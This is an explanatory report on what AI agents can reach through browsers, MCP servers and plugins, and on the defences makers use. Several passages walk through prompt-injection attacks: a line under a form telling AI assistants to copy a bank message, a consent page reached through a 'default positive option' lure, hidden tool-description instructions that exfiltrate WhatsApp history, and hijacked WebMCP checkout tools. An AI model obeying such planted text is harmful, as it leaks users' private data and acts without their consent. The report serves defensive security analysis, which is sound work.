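The guard's 33% score overstates how well it blocks forbidden requests. Of its 576 correct answers, 480 were for permitted requests, which it only had to let through, and 96 were for forbidden requests that arrived through the screen. It stopped none of the other 1,060 requests that the system should have refused. A shared policy fixed most of these failures but missed 292 cases. In 96 of them, the agent switched routes after approval, and in another 96, the situation changed between approval and action. In the remaining 100, a permitted read and a permitted message would together have disclosed protected data.

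These percentages don't estimate how often real agents get around a rule. Zhu and Wang generated the scenarios and defined the right answers, so the perfect score shows that the program follows its own specification. They also kept the code and test records private, so others can't repeat the test. Their logical result, that a guard can't stop a request that never passes through it, does carry over to other systems.

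The method would be hard to apply to an ordinary laptop because it needs a complete list of routes and can't work out the effect of an arbitrary shell command. Zhu and Wang recommend that a shell offer only a fixed set of operations or stay outside the protected system. Their screen requests come from known forms with labeled fields, whereas a desktop agent clicks at coordinates in apps from many makers.

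If a company controls its own database, it's simpler to give the agent a separate account that can't delete records. All five routes then fail, provided each of them uses that account. But an agent working on the screen usually uses the user's own login, and in that case the company can't take away the agent's right to delete records without taking it away from the user too.

### The gap between looking and clicking

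By the time an agent clicks, its screenshot is usually several seconds old. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured this gap on ten OSWorld benchmark tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 operating an Ubuntu desktop. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Ten tasks with one model are too few for a general figure, and a faster model would shorten the gap. But some delay is unavoidable because the model has to process the screenshot before it can choose a target.

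The screen can change while the model is choosing an action. If a new email arrives before the model clicks to delete a message, the list may move down a row. The click still goes to the old position and deletes the wrong message. Malicious software could also change the screen deliberately during this time. In the attacks Xu considers, that software is already running in the user's session and could do a lot of damage without the agent, but the agent may have approvals and access that the software lacks.

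A harness can reduce the risk by comparing the screen with the screenshot immediately before each click and starting over if they differ. This takes little time, but it can't detect a change that leaves the picture the same, such as a button that now sends a form to a different address. The gap between screenshot and click grows when the harness runs several actions from one screenshot or waits for the user's approval. If the user takes two minutes to approve an action, the harness needs a new screenshot before it clicks.

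## What can an agent reach through a web browser?

Through a web browser, an agent can change records at a bank, a shop or an employer, whereas a click in a desktop app usually changes something on the user's own computer. If the browser is signed in to the user's accounts, the agent can do most of what the user can do on those sites, and the sites will usually record its actions as the user's own.

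### Sessions and cookies

Websites handle each request for a page separately, so they need a way to recognize someone who signed in a minute ago. Most do it like this:

1. The user enters a password and perhaps a code from a phone.
2. The site opens a session, a record that this visitor has signed in, and sends the browser a cookie, a small piece of text that identifies the session.
3. The browser stores the cookie and attaches it to every later request to that site.
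4. The site looks up the session and responds as it would to the user.

From then on, the cookie identifies the user in place of the password. The site can't check who is at the keyboard, so it treats any request that carries the cookie as the user's. An agent that opens a page in that browser doesn't need to know the password or read the cookie, because the browser attaches the cookie automatically. This is another case of ambient authority, and it covers every site where the user is signed in. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) uses "session" to mean all of that browser state.

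On a bank's website, the agent can read balances and statements. Many banks ask for a fresh code before a transfer to somebody new, which the agent can't supply without the user's phone. But a payment to an existing payee may take only a few clicks, and ordering from a shop can be just as quick if the user's card and address are saved. Employers often use single sign-on, where one login opens many systems, so an agent filing an expense claim may also be able to open the customer database. Google promotes this broad access as an advantage of Chrome for companies, because the agent can draw on an employee's open documents, work applications and corporate identity.

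Access to an email account may extend an agent's reach the most, because other sites send their password-reset links there. The agent can request a reset at a shop where the user isn't signed in, open the link and choose a new password. It can do the same for any account whose password can be reset by email alone.

### Why the site's logs show the user

A site's log typically records the account, the network address and the type of browser. When an agent works in the user's own browser, all three match the user's. If the agent orders ten kettles instead of one, the shop's records look the same as if the user had ordered ten.

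Websites can detect agents by their behavior. Wang (2026), in *FP-Agent*, had seven browsing agents and a group of people book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test website. The technical details of the browser did little to distinguish agents that used the same one, but typing, scrolling and mouse movements separated the agents from the people and from each other. Wang's classifier detected all seven agents, while the bot detection of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, detected one. Kang, Jeong and Sheffey (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, combined behavior with traces in the network connection and identified six agent frameworks with 100% accuracy.

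Both studies used sites that the researchers had set up to record far more than an ordinary log does, and an agent's developer could change how it types. A more dependable method is for the agent to identify itself. ChatGPT's cloud browser adds a cryptographic signature to its requests, which a site can check with a public key, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. The signature proves that a request came from ChatGPT, but not that the user wanted the action.

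### The same-origin policy

Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops a script on one origin from reading pages from another. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (such as https), host name and port (the number that identifies a service on a server). Without this policy, any page a user visited could read the webmail open in another tab.

The same-origin policy restricts scripts in web pages, but it doesn't restrict an agent that operates the browser as a person does. The agent can read one tab and type what it found into another. People do this when they copy and paste, but they usually know which site each piece of text came from and why they are moving it. A model, by contrast, receives text from both sites in one prompt.

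Suppose a user has webmail open at https://mail.example and asks an agent to register a new kettle at https://kettles.example, using the order number on the emailed receipt:

1. The agent finds the receipt in the mail tab and reads it, which adds its text to the prompt.
2. The agent opens the registration form. If a script on that page tried to read the mail tab, the browser would block it.
3. The agent types the order number into the form. Data has now crossed from one origin to the other, as the user wanted.
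4. A line under the form tells AI assistants to include the customer's latest message from a bank "for verification". If the model obeys, the agent returns to the mail tab, copies the message into the form and submits it.

Nothing in step 4 would make the browser treat it differently from step 3, because in both steps something with the user's rights read a page and filled in a form. The kettle company may also be innocent, since a customer could have planted the line in a product review.

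In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven products for this weakness in January and February 2026. They built test pages with frames, which are pages embedded in other pages, and asked each agent to summarize or act on them. ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet all read frames from other origins. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox did not. On Atlas, the researchers carried out complete attacks in which a page stole text from a frame inside it and a frame stole text from the page around it. The second attack is more worrying because advertisements are often frames, while many sensitive sites refuse to load inside another site's page.

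Chrome, Claude and Comet met the conditions for the same attack, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner's prompt injections failed against them. The researchers had not tried to write sophisticated ones. They conclude that in such products the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection, and they recommend that users avoid these browsers for now.

Information from a web page can also appear in later answers through the assistant's memory. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed the animals that a fictional Alice had named on pages visited earlier. A false phone number from a fake bank page could reappear in the same way, even if the page contained no injected instructions.

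An agent's actions can also cross from one origin to another. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, a user asks an agent to read an update about a billing export and summarize the next steps. A note on that page says an access review is blocking the work and advises the agent to use "the default positive option" on the next screen. A link leads to a consent page on a second origin, where that option approves access the user never mentioned.

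One remedy is to apply the browser's same-origin policy to agents. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, found that existing products frequently carried data across origins even without an attack. They built SOPGuard to enforce the policy by asking for approval when an agent sends data to a different origin. *SPIDES* (2026) argues that origins are a poor guide to harm. Some transfers between sites are what the user asked for, like the kettle's order number, and some harmful transfers stay within one origin. For example, a malicious direct message on a social network can tell an agent to copy the user's private recovery email into their public profile.

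The objection is sound, but the boundary still has some use. A rule based on origins would stop the theft in step 4 if the user read the approval request carefully. It would also interrupt step 3, even though the user asked for that transfer.

### Four ways to give an agent a browser

What an agent can reach depends largely on whose cookies its browser holds:

| Arrangement | Current example | Signed-in sites within reach |
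|---|---|---|
| Extension in the user's own browser | Claude in Chrome; ChatGPT's Codex Chrome extension | Every site signed in under that browser profile, from the start |
| Browser built into the assistant | Claude Cowork; ChatGPT's desktop app | None at first, then any the user signs in to or, in Cowork, imports |
| Separate AI browser | Perplexity's Comet | Any the user signs in to there, which may be all of them if it becomes the main browser |
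| Remote browser in the cloud | ChatGPT Work | None at first, then any the user signs in to through a form |

A browser extension gives an agent the most access with the least effort. OpenAI's extension can use the user's existing tabs, cookies and other Chrome extensions, according to the company's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Claude's extension would read a password hidden behind dots and run its own JavaScript inside pages. An agent can sometimes get this kind of access without an extension. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, a different product from Claude Cowork, works in a hidden Edge tab with the sites the user is already signed in to.

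A built-in browser starts empty but may later hold the user's logins. When Cowork's browser first opens, it offers to import cookies so that the user stays signed in. According to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, every site on the import list is selected by default, although banking, email and sign-in providers are listed first and labelled. A user who accepts the list unchanged copies all those sessions to the agent's browser without typing a password, and Claude can use them in later tasks on that computer.

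OpenAI announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that Atlas, the best-known separate AI browser, would stop working on August 9, 2026. Separate AI browsers are harder to define as a category now that Chrome and Edge have their own agents, because those agents run in a browser that already holds years of the user's logins.

A cloud browser doesn't use the user's tabs, saved passwords or existing sessions. Unlike a browser on the user's laptop, it also can't normally open pages that exist only on a home or office network, such as a router's settings. OpenAI's cloud browser couldn't sign in to websites when it launched, and Notebookcheck dates the addition of sign-in to August 25, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the user now types the password into a form that sends it directly to the remote browser, so the model doesn't see it. But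 the session remains available for future tasks until it expires or the user clears it, and the agent can keep working after the user's computer is off.

Hiding the password from the agent is worthwhile because a leaked password might open other accounts. But once the user has signed in, the agent has the same access in that session whether or not it saw the password.

### What the makers advise

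Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, legal documents or medical information, to open work accounts with sensitive company data, or to visit sites with other people's personal information. Anthropic gives similar advice for the built-in browser. Following this advice literally would rule out much of what people do online for work.

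For the extension, Anthropic also recommends a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. This is probably the most useful step on the list, because each profile has its own cookies. An agent in a profile that has never signed in to the bank can open the bank's public home page but not the user's account.

OpenAI is more permissive. Its example tasks for the cloud browser include comparing plans in a utility account and updating records in accounting software. It advises users to check addresses and sign-in previews and to review sensitive steps themselves.

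### Limits by site and by action

The simplest limit is a list of allowed or blocked sites. Claude in Chrome blocks adult sites and known sources of pirated content, and company administrators can add their own lists. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner described banking sites as blocked too, but according to Anthropic's current page, Claude asks permission before using financial sites. Users who relied on the old block would need to notice the change. Anthropic also warns that Cowork's network restrictions don't cover Claude in Chrome, so a site that a company blocks in Cowork may still be open in Claude in Chrome.

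By default, ChatGPT's cloud browser requests the user's permission before it visits a new site. The user can instead let ChatGPT review each address, or allow every site, which OpenAI doesn't recommend. OpenAI has ChatGPT request separate approval for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, even on sites it already has permission to visit.

Claude's written rules for purchases are stricter. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits Claude from making purchases or creating accounts in any mode, and requires explicit permission for permanent deletions and for granting authorizations. The guide also describes a "Skip all approvals" mode, in which nothing automatically checks Claude's actions. This suggests that the prohibitions in that mode depend largely on the model's own behavior.

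Google's Chrome uses some checks that follow a fixed rule and others that need judgment. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), written by a member of Chrome's security team, explains that the browser compares each address with a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals, and asks the user before the agent visits one. Ordinary code can do this reliably for any site on the list. The agent also "will try to pause" before a purchase or a message, which requires software to recognize that a click will make a purchase or send a message.

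### Chrome's restriction to relevant sites

Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, argued that browsers are better placed than desktop operating systems to limit an agent because they already isolate sites from one another. A browser could let users choose which sites an agent may use and enforce that choice. Three months later, Parker described a related design called Agent Origin Sets, in which software makes most of those choices.

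For each task, a separate component decides which origins are relevant. It doesn't see web content, so a malicious page can't be used to inject instructions into it directly. The agent can read pages from origins marked read-only, and can also click and type on those marked read-writable. If a user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site might be read-only and the supermarket read-writable. An instruction in a comment under the recipe to post the user's address on a forum would then fail, because the forum is not among the relevant origins. Chrome also leaves frames from unrelated origins out of what the model receives.

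An agent could leak a secret just by opening a web address that contains it, so web addresses need a separate check. Chrome allows an address that the model composes only if it is known and public.

The protection depends on how narrow the sets are. Any data the agent can read can flow to any site where it can write, so a task that needs both the user's mail and a public forum could leak the mail to the forum. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance, or how well that decision withstands malicious input. Parker acknowledged that the first version tracked only the read-writable set. In the tests a few weeks later, Gemini in Chrome still read frames from other origins.

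### WebMCP: tools that a page offers

WebMCP is a proposed standard that lets a web page offer tools to an agent directly. An airline's page might register a tool called `search_flights`, with a description in plain English and fields for two airports and a date. The agent fills in the fields and calls the tool, the browser runs the page's own JavaScript function, and the agent gets structured results without using the buttons and forms made for people.

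The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is a draft, not an official web standard. Google (2026) has offered it for trial on live sites since Chrome 149. ChatGPT's desktop app already uses it in its built-in browser under the name "site tools".

These tools run in the user's signed-in session. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* warns that they may offer functions that don't otherwise appear on the page. Opening a page can therefore add actions to the action surface that the user can't see on the page itself. In ChatGPT, an arrow in the address bar opens a list of the page's tools, which shows whether each can make changes. ChatGPT also reviews every call and asks for confirmation before a sensitive one.

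Developers can label a tool as read-only, as consequential, or as likely to return untrusted content. The consequential label lets the browser or agent ask the user before running the tool, according to Google's guidance for websites (Google, 2026). But the site supplies the labels, and a dishonest site can label a tool read-only when it isn't. In separate guidance for agent makers, Google (2026) advises assuming that a tool changes something unless it is clearly marked otherwise, and restricting the agent to the origins the task needs.

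The standard's designers have discussed how to limit access to tools across origins. In the minutes of W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), held in April, one participant worried that another site could exploit a bank's transaction tool without calling it, by writing a convincing prompt injection. A colleague replied that an attacker could just as well trick the user into making the transaction by hand. The group decided that a page should specify which other origins may use a tool when it registers the tool. By default, other sites can't see or call the tool, but the browser's agent can.

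### Scripts that share a page's origin

That protection doesn't separate scripts within one page. Commercial pages often load scripts from other companies, for advertising or visitor statistics, and each script runs with the origin of the page that includes it. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) had already reported in June that a third-party script could alter a page's tools while an agent was using them.

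*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, August 2026) traces the problem to the draft standard, which doesn't record which script owns a tool. The researchers acted as a compromised advertising script and tried to overwrite or remove tools that the site had registered. All 20 attacks succeeded. A hijacked `checkout` tool could keep its name while sending the order details elsewhere.

A hostile script in a shop's page can read that page and act on it even without an agent. An agent makes the script more dangerous because the script can send the agent instructions through a tool's description or output, and the agent may also have the user's mail open in another tab.

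Lee and colleagues' remedy resembles the capabilities Hardy favored. When a script registers a tool, the browser gives it an unforgeable handle, and only a script with that handle can change or remove the tool. With these handles, successful attacks fell from 20 to none. But a hostile script also gets a handle when it registers its own tool, and it can claim a useful name before the legitimate script does. The researchers therefore want browsers to record which script registered each tool, and sites to declare which scripts they trust.

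They ran these tests on a polyfill, which is JavaScript that imitates a browser feature, using the draft of June 17, 2026. The results are good evidence of a gap in that draft, which a later draft could close, but they don't establish how Chrome's own implementation behaves.

Text returned by a tool can also stay in the conversation after the tool is removed. In another of their tests, a tool on one page returned text that called for a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to a second page. Removing the tool during the move reduced the attack's success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the text was still in the conversation. ChatGPT's site tools also become unavailable when the user closes their page, but closing the page doesn't by itself erase what the model has already read. Before a task on a sensitive site, closing the old tabs and starting a new conversation is safer than only closing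 the tabs.

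## What do MCP servers and plugins add?

An MCP server gives an agent more tools, and a plugin can add servers, instructions and code in one installation. MCP server tools resemble those a web page offers through WebMCP, but they don't need an open page. While the server stays connected, they can search a mailbox, query a company's database or control an app on the user's computer.

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in November 2024, and the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation now governs it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits. That figure includes automatic downloads by build systems, so it suggests wide use among developers but doesn't measure the number of users.

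### How a tool call travels

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) describes three parts of an MCP system. The host is the app that runs the agent, such as Claude Desktop or ChatGPT, and it contains the harness. A client inside the host manages the connection to a server. The server is the program that offers the tools.

Suppose a user has connected a mail server and asks when Dana wants to meet:

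1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request.
2. The server returns its list. Each entry has a name, such as `search_messages`, a description in plain English, and a schema, which defines the inputs the tool accepts.
3. The host adds the entries to the prompt along with the user's question.
4. The model returns a call that names `search_messages` and gives "Dana" as the sender.
5. The host compares the call with its rules and may ask the user. If the call passes, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the same name and inputs.
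6. The server searches the mailbox and returns the matching messages. The host adds them to the prompt, and the model answers the question or requests another call.

In step 4, the model reads the tool descriptions and the question in one prompt and produces the call that seems to fit. A vague description can therefore lead it to the wrong tool, and a dishonest one can lead it to call that tool when it should call another. In step 6, everything in Dana's email enters the prompt, including any instructions hidden there.

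Many published accounts of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), including Acharya and Gupta's, describe connections that begin with a handshake in which client and server agree on what each supports. The July 28, 2026, version of MCP removed the handshake, and each request now carries that information, as a sample call from Google shows. Clients can also keep a copy of the tool list for a period that the server sets (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Keeping a copy doesn't stop the tools from changing, since the code behind a tool such as `search_messages` can change while its name and description stay the same.

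### Local and remote servers

The Agentic AI Foundation says MCP began with a single app exchanging messages with a local server, a process on the same computer. The app starts that process like any other program, usually with the user's permissions.

The tool list limits what the model can request from a local server, but it doesn't limit the server's own code. A server whose only tool reports the weather could read the user's SSH keys as soon as it starts. Codex's sandbox for shell commands wouldn't stop it.

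A remote server runs on somebody else's computer and can't open files on the user's laptop. It receives only what the agent sends it. Its reach comes from an online account, which the user typically connects through a standard called OAuth:

1. The user selects "Connect", and the host opens the account provider's sign-in page.
2. The user signs in there, so the agent doesn't receive the password.
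3. The provider lists the scopes the software has requested, which are named permissions such as reading mail, and the user approves them.
4. The provider issues an access token, a string of characters that authorizes requests within those scopes.

The software that holds the token can then act in the account until the token expires or someone revokes it. Many providers also issue a second token that renews the first, so the connection may last for months.

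A plugin can give an agent no more access than the connected account has. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* explains that calls through a connected app inherit the provider's permissions, and OpenAI applies the same rule to the Data plugin it released in September 2026 for business databases. An agent connected to a junior employee's account can't query a table that the employee can't open, but the same plugin may reach the whole company's financial records when a finance director uses it.

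Some servers give access to both local files and an online account. For example, a local server for a mail service runs with the user's rights on the laptop and holds a token for the mailbox, so anyone evaluating it has to consider the files as well as the account.

Disconnecting can take more than one step. According to OpenAI, uninstalling a Codex plugin removes the bundle but leaves its connectors installed until the user manages them in ChatGPT. The account provider usually has a page of connected apps where users can also revoke access, even if they no longer remember which agent holds the token.

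### From "read and send" to a list of actions

ChatGPT's connector for iCloud Mail is a useful example because its description is so short. MacRumors reported on October 27, 2026, that it can search and read mail, manage messages and drafts, send email, and look up contacts. Each phrase covers many possible actions:

| Access | Some things an agent could do with it |
|---|---|
| Search and read mail | Open a ten-year-old tax letter, a medical result or a password-reset link |
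| Manage messages and drafts | Move a bank's fraud warning out of the inbox, or change a draft that the user is about to send |
| Send email | Write to anyone in the user's name, accept an offer, or pass on text from another message |
| Look up contacts | Find the private address of the user's doctor or employer |

The exact list depends on the inputs each tool accepts. If the sending tool has a field for attachments, the agent may be able to send files as well as text. A user has to look at the tool to find out what "send" on the consent page covers.

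Scopes usually divide an account by operation, not by person or subject. Gmail has separate scopes for reading and sending, but none that covers only the messages from one client. An agent answering a question about Dana's meeting needs one message, but the narrowest scope that lets it read the text gives it access to the whole mailbox.

The scope a server obtains may also permit more than its current tools do. For example, an MCP server for email might obtain a scope that includes deletion but offer only tools for searching and reading, so the agent can't yet delete anything through it. If the developer later adds a `delete_message` tool, the existing token already covers it, and the mail provider has no reason to ask the user for permission again. Whether the user notices the new tool depends on the host.

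Hosts often use a tool's labels to decide when to ask the user for approval. OpenAI's *Plugins*, a set of rules and guides, requires developers to label whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, and whether it affects outside systems or the public. Sending data out must count as a write action, even if the tool changes nothing in the user's account. Codex requires approval for any tool call labeled as destructive.

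The developer writes those labels, as with WebMCP. OpenAI checks them before it lists a plugin in its public directory, and names wrong or missing labels as a common reason for rejection. But users can also add a server they choose after accepting a warning, and a deletion tool on that server may not be labeled destructive.

OpenAI's *Package your plugin* shows a firmer option for Codex users, with settings that turn off every tool not on a list and require approval for each call. A user could leave `search_messages` on and `send_message` off. This works even if the labels are wrong, as long as `search_messages` only searches.

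### What the specification asks of hosts

Under the MCP specification, the host must get the user's explicit consent before it invokes a tool, and must not pass the user's data elsewhere without consent. The specification also advises treating tools as arbitrary code and making sure users understand what each one does before they authorize it.

A `tools/call` request has the same form whether the user read a clear explanation, clicked "Allow" by reflex or never saw a prompt, so the server can't tell which happened. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) quotes the specification's statement that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The paper adds that MCP has no way to limit consent to particular inputs or to revoke consent given earlier.

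An individual draft filed with the IETF, which develops internet standards, goes further and states that the specification contains no normative security requirements, meaning none that software must meet to conform. This seems to conflict with the consent rules that Li and colleagues describe. The conflict matters less to users than it seems, because a host can skip the consent prompt and still exchange valid messages with every server.

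The July 2026 MCP specification leaves this burden on the host. According to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, it shifts critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators, who have 12 months to adapt.

Li and colleagues describe a consent prompt that can permit more than the user intends. An agent tries to email a brochure with a tool called `send_email_with_attachment`, and the host offers "Allow" or "Always Allow". If the user picks "Always Allow", the host records only the tool's name, so the agent can later send any file to any recipient without another prompt.

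Limiting the rule to a project doesn't necessarily help. In another example from Li and colleagues, a Claude Code user always allows a file-search tool while working in a sales folder. The rule limits when the agent may use the tool without asking, but the tool can still search the entire home folder. Li and colleagues propose prompts that tie consent to the file and the recipient.

### The four attack surfaces of MCP

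Acharya and Gupta's April 2026 framework sorts the places where an attacker can interfere with MCP into four surfaces. Each includes ways to use the agent's tools against its user.

The **tool surface** is the boundary between the model and the tool definitions, including descriptions, schemas and returned values. The security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on this surface by hiding instructions in the description of a "Fact of the Day" tool. An agent that also had access to WhatsApp could follow them and send out the user's whole chat history. The user had no reason to connect a daily fact with WhatsApp, but the attack worked because text from both servers was in the same prompt.

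Acharya and Gupta also cite MCPTox, a benchmark that tested poisoned tool descriptions with 1,312 malicious cases on 45 real servers. The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, so the figure is a poor guide to current models. Their explanation, that a model good at following instructions may also be good at following an attacker's, is still relevant.

The **transport surface** is the channel between client and server. An attacker who captures a valid message might resend it and trigger the same action twice. The framework also lists the theft of session identifiers, but the July version of the protocol removed those identifiers, so that attack no longer applies in the form described.

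The **server surface** covers the server's code, its sign-in methods and the packages it depends on. A developer can change a tool after the user has approved it, or an attacker can take over an abandoned package and publish a new version under the trusted name.

The **composition surface** appears when several servers, tools or agents work on the same task. A tool that reads files and a tool that sends email may each be harmless alone, but an agent with both can email the files to an outsider. Reviewing either tool separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

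### What a plugin contains

A plugin packages several additions so that the user can install them together. Anthropic describes the main contents of a plugin for Claude Code, and they affect the action surface in different ways:

- **Skills** are written instructions that Claude loads when they seem relevant. They needn't grant any new access, but they direct the access that Claude already has. A skill for monthly reports could, for example, include a step that uploads each finished report.
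- **MCP servers** run alongside every session in which the plugin is on, and give Claude their tools.
- **Hooks** are commands that Claude Code runs at set events, such as after every edit. The program starts them without waiting for the model to choose them, so the model's caution is no protection against a harmful hook.
- **Agents** are definitions of subagents to which Claude can delegate part of a task.

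An enabled plugin is part of every session its installation covers, even when the user doesn't need it. The names and descriptions of its skills and agents are in the prompt on every turn. Anthropic summarizes the plugin's permissions as "what the plugin runs, it runs as you".

In *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, an article for the software company Red Hat, Kapner (2026) warns that a plugin gives outside code full access to a developer's terminal, local files and environment variables. Environment variables are settings that programs pass to one another, and they often hold API keys. Kapner adds that most developers install plugins without reading any of the code.

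Kapner also says the marketplace has no central vetting, code signing or sandboxing. The claim about vetting is too broad, because Anthropic automatically screens submissions to its community marketplace before listing them. But a marketplace is only a catalog that anyone can publish, so a plugin from a colleague's catalog may have had no review at all. Even a screened plugin runs with the user's rights.

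OpenAI's public directory doesn't accept plugins with hooks, the riskiest component, and Codex skips the hooks in other plugins until the user has reviewed and trusted them. OpenAI also asks developers to host MCP servers for public plugins on the internet instead of on the user's computer. A malicious remote server can still misuse the account it's connected to, but it can't directly read the user's home folder.

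### What one click approves

Current versions of Claude Code show a "Will install" list before installing a plugin, according to Aident's *How to Use the Claude Code Setup Plugin Safely*. The list includes commands, agents, skills, hooks and servers. It shows that a plugin has a hook but can't show everything the hook's code will do, so users have good reason to read that code.

Installing a plugin also sets where it is active. In Claude Code, the user can install it for every project on the computer or only for the current one. They can also record it in a project's shared settings, which enables it for everyone who works on that project, although each person still has to install it. If someone installs a plugin for every project but needs it only for one small website, it could also be running when they open a client's confidential code.

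Users who click to install a plugin may also be approving code that hasn't been written yet. Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial*, a consultancy's review, reports that by default, Claude Code automatically updates plugins from Anthropic's official marketplaces but not those from third-party marketplaces. An update can add a hook or a server to a plugin that contained only instructions when the user installed it.

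Automatic updates also deliver security fixes, so users who turn them off no longer get those fixes automatically. The alternative is to pin a plugin to an exact version. Anthropic's community catalog does this by recording a commit identifier, which specifies one exact state of the code. If the author changes the code, users keep getting the recorded version until the catalog records a new one.

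In OpenAI's marketplace format, an entry can name either an exact commit or a package with a version range such as `^1.2.0`, which accepts later releases up to but not including 2.0.0. Codex downloads such packages without running their setup scripts, so those scripts can't be used for an attack as they can with `npm install`. The plugin's ordinary code can still change from one release to the next.

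A few systems ask for approval again when a plugin changes. In Codex, trust in a hook applies to its current definition. That definition may be a single line that starts a script, so a careful reviewer also reads the script. OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer, asks when the user installs, enables or updates a plugin from an unverified source to consent to its capabilities.

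None of these checks detects a change inside a remote server, because its operator can replace the code without sending anything to the user's computer. Anthropic's *Read and Send iMessages* (2026), an entry in its connector directory, includes a general warning that Anthropic can't verify that developers' tools will work as intended "or that they won't change".

### A server that copied every email

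*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that MCP makes tool integration a supply-chain problem, because tools come from independent authors whom the user may have no reason to trust. The postmark-mcp package is an example of this problem.

The package let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service, though Postmark had not made it. Its first 15 versions behaved normally. Version 1.0.16 secretly blind-copied each message to an outside address. The security firm Koi Security exposed the copying in September 2025.

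An approval prompt for each email wouldn't have caught this. The host can show the user the recipient and text in the model's call, but the server added the extra address after receiving that call. The model had made no mistake and nobody had injected a prompt. The package needed only permission to send email, which is what people installed it to do.

Pinning an earlier version would have protected existing users until they chose to update, but not someone whose first install was version 1.0.16. That person would have had to read the code or rely on someone who had.

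### A project folder that could run code

Users install plugins deliberately, but a project folder can also contain hooks and server settings so that everyone working on the project shares the same setup. Claude Code therefore asks users whether they trust a folder the first time they open it.

That safeguard had a flaw, listed in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-59536. Until Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111, Claude Code could run code from a project before the user had accepted the trust prompt. An attacker could publish a project with harmful settings and wait for someone to download it and start Claude Code inside it.

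The fix restored the prompt, but users still have to decide whether to accept it, and accepting it for a stranger's project may allow the stranger's code to run. Looking through the project's settings first is safer, as is opening the project in a virtual machine that holds no keys or personal files.

### ChatGPT's plugin for Apple Messages

On August 20, 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search, draft and send messages through Apple's Messages app. It handles iMessage, SMS and RCS, the newer standard for phone texts. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026), it works in ChatGPT Work and Codex on Macs with Apple's own processors, but not in ordinary chats. Unlike most connectors, it has no online account to connect to. It reaches the messages through macOS, and the permissions it needs were not designed for this purpose:

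| macOS permission | Why the plugin needs it | What else the permission opens |
|---|---|---|
| Full Disk Access | To search the messages stored on the Mac | Almost all the user's stored data, including mail, Safari data and backups |
| Automation | To send a message through the Messages app | Other actions that Messages makes available to scripts |
| Contacts | To find people by name | The rest of the address book |
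| Accessibility | To operate the Messages app | The contents and controls of other apps |

Reports differ on the last row, Accessibility. The Rundown University's *How To Connect ChatGPT to iMessage (and What It Can Do)* shows a setup screen that requests only the first three permissions. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026), a Fortune article, includes Accessibility among the permissions users must approve, and MacRumors also mentions it. The reports may differ because many users had already granted it for computer use. System Settings lists the permissions ChatGPT has.

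The plugin needs Full Disk Access to open a single database, because macOS has no narrower permission for Messages alone. AiMessage is another program that reads Apple messages, and its manual, *Permissions*, explains that macOS blocks access to that database without Full Disk Access, whatever the ordinary file permissions allow.

Full Disk Access can also make a smaller permission redundant. According to its documentation, macos-messages, a tool with the same purpose, can read the Contacts database without further permission once it has Full Disk Access. Refusing the Contacts request then doesn't keep the address book private from a tool that has Full Disk Access.

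macOS gives these permissions to the ChatGPT app and not to the plugin inside it. Commands that Codex runs may therefore benefit too, as tools in Terminal do, though Codex's own sandbox may still restrict them. Proton, which sells privacy software, makes a related point: the permission doesn't mean that ChatGPT reads everything on the Mac, but a bug or a malicious instruction could do much more damage.

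### What happens to the messages

OpenAI told Fortune that ChatGPT doesn't build an index of the user's messages and reads them only when a request calls for it. For example, if the user asks for a summary of a conversation with one contact, ChatGPT reads that thread. OpenAI builds these limits into its own software, and Full Disk Access would permit much more.

OpenAI also told Fortune that conversations in the desktop app, including any message text in them, stay on the Mac by default. This describes only where they are stored, since the model runs on OpenAI's servers and text has to be sent there to be summarized. If the user chooses to keep a conversation in the cloud, its message text is kept there under the same rules as the rest of the conversation and may also be used in ChatGPT's memory.

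A summary of a user's messages can reveal what no single message does. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* points out that ChatGPT can analyze the user's message archive to show whom they talk to and about what, which it calls considerably more revealing than writing a text.

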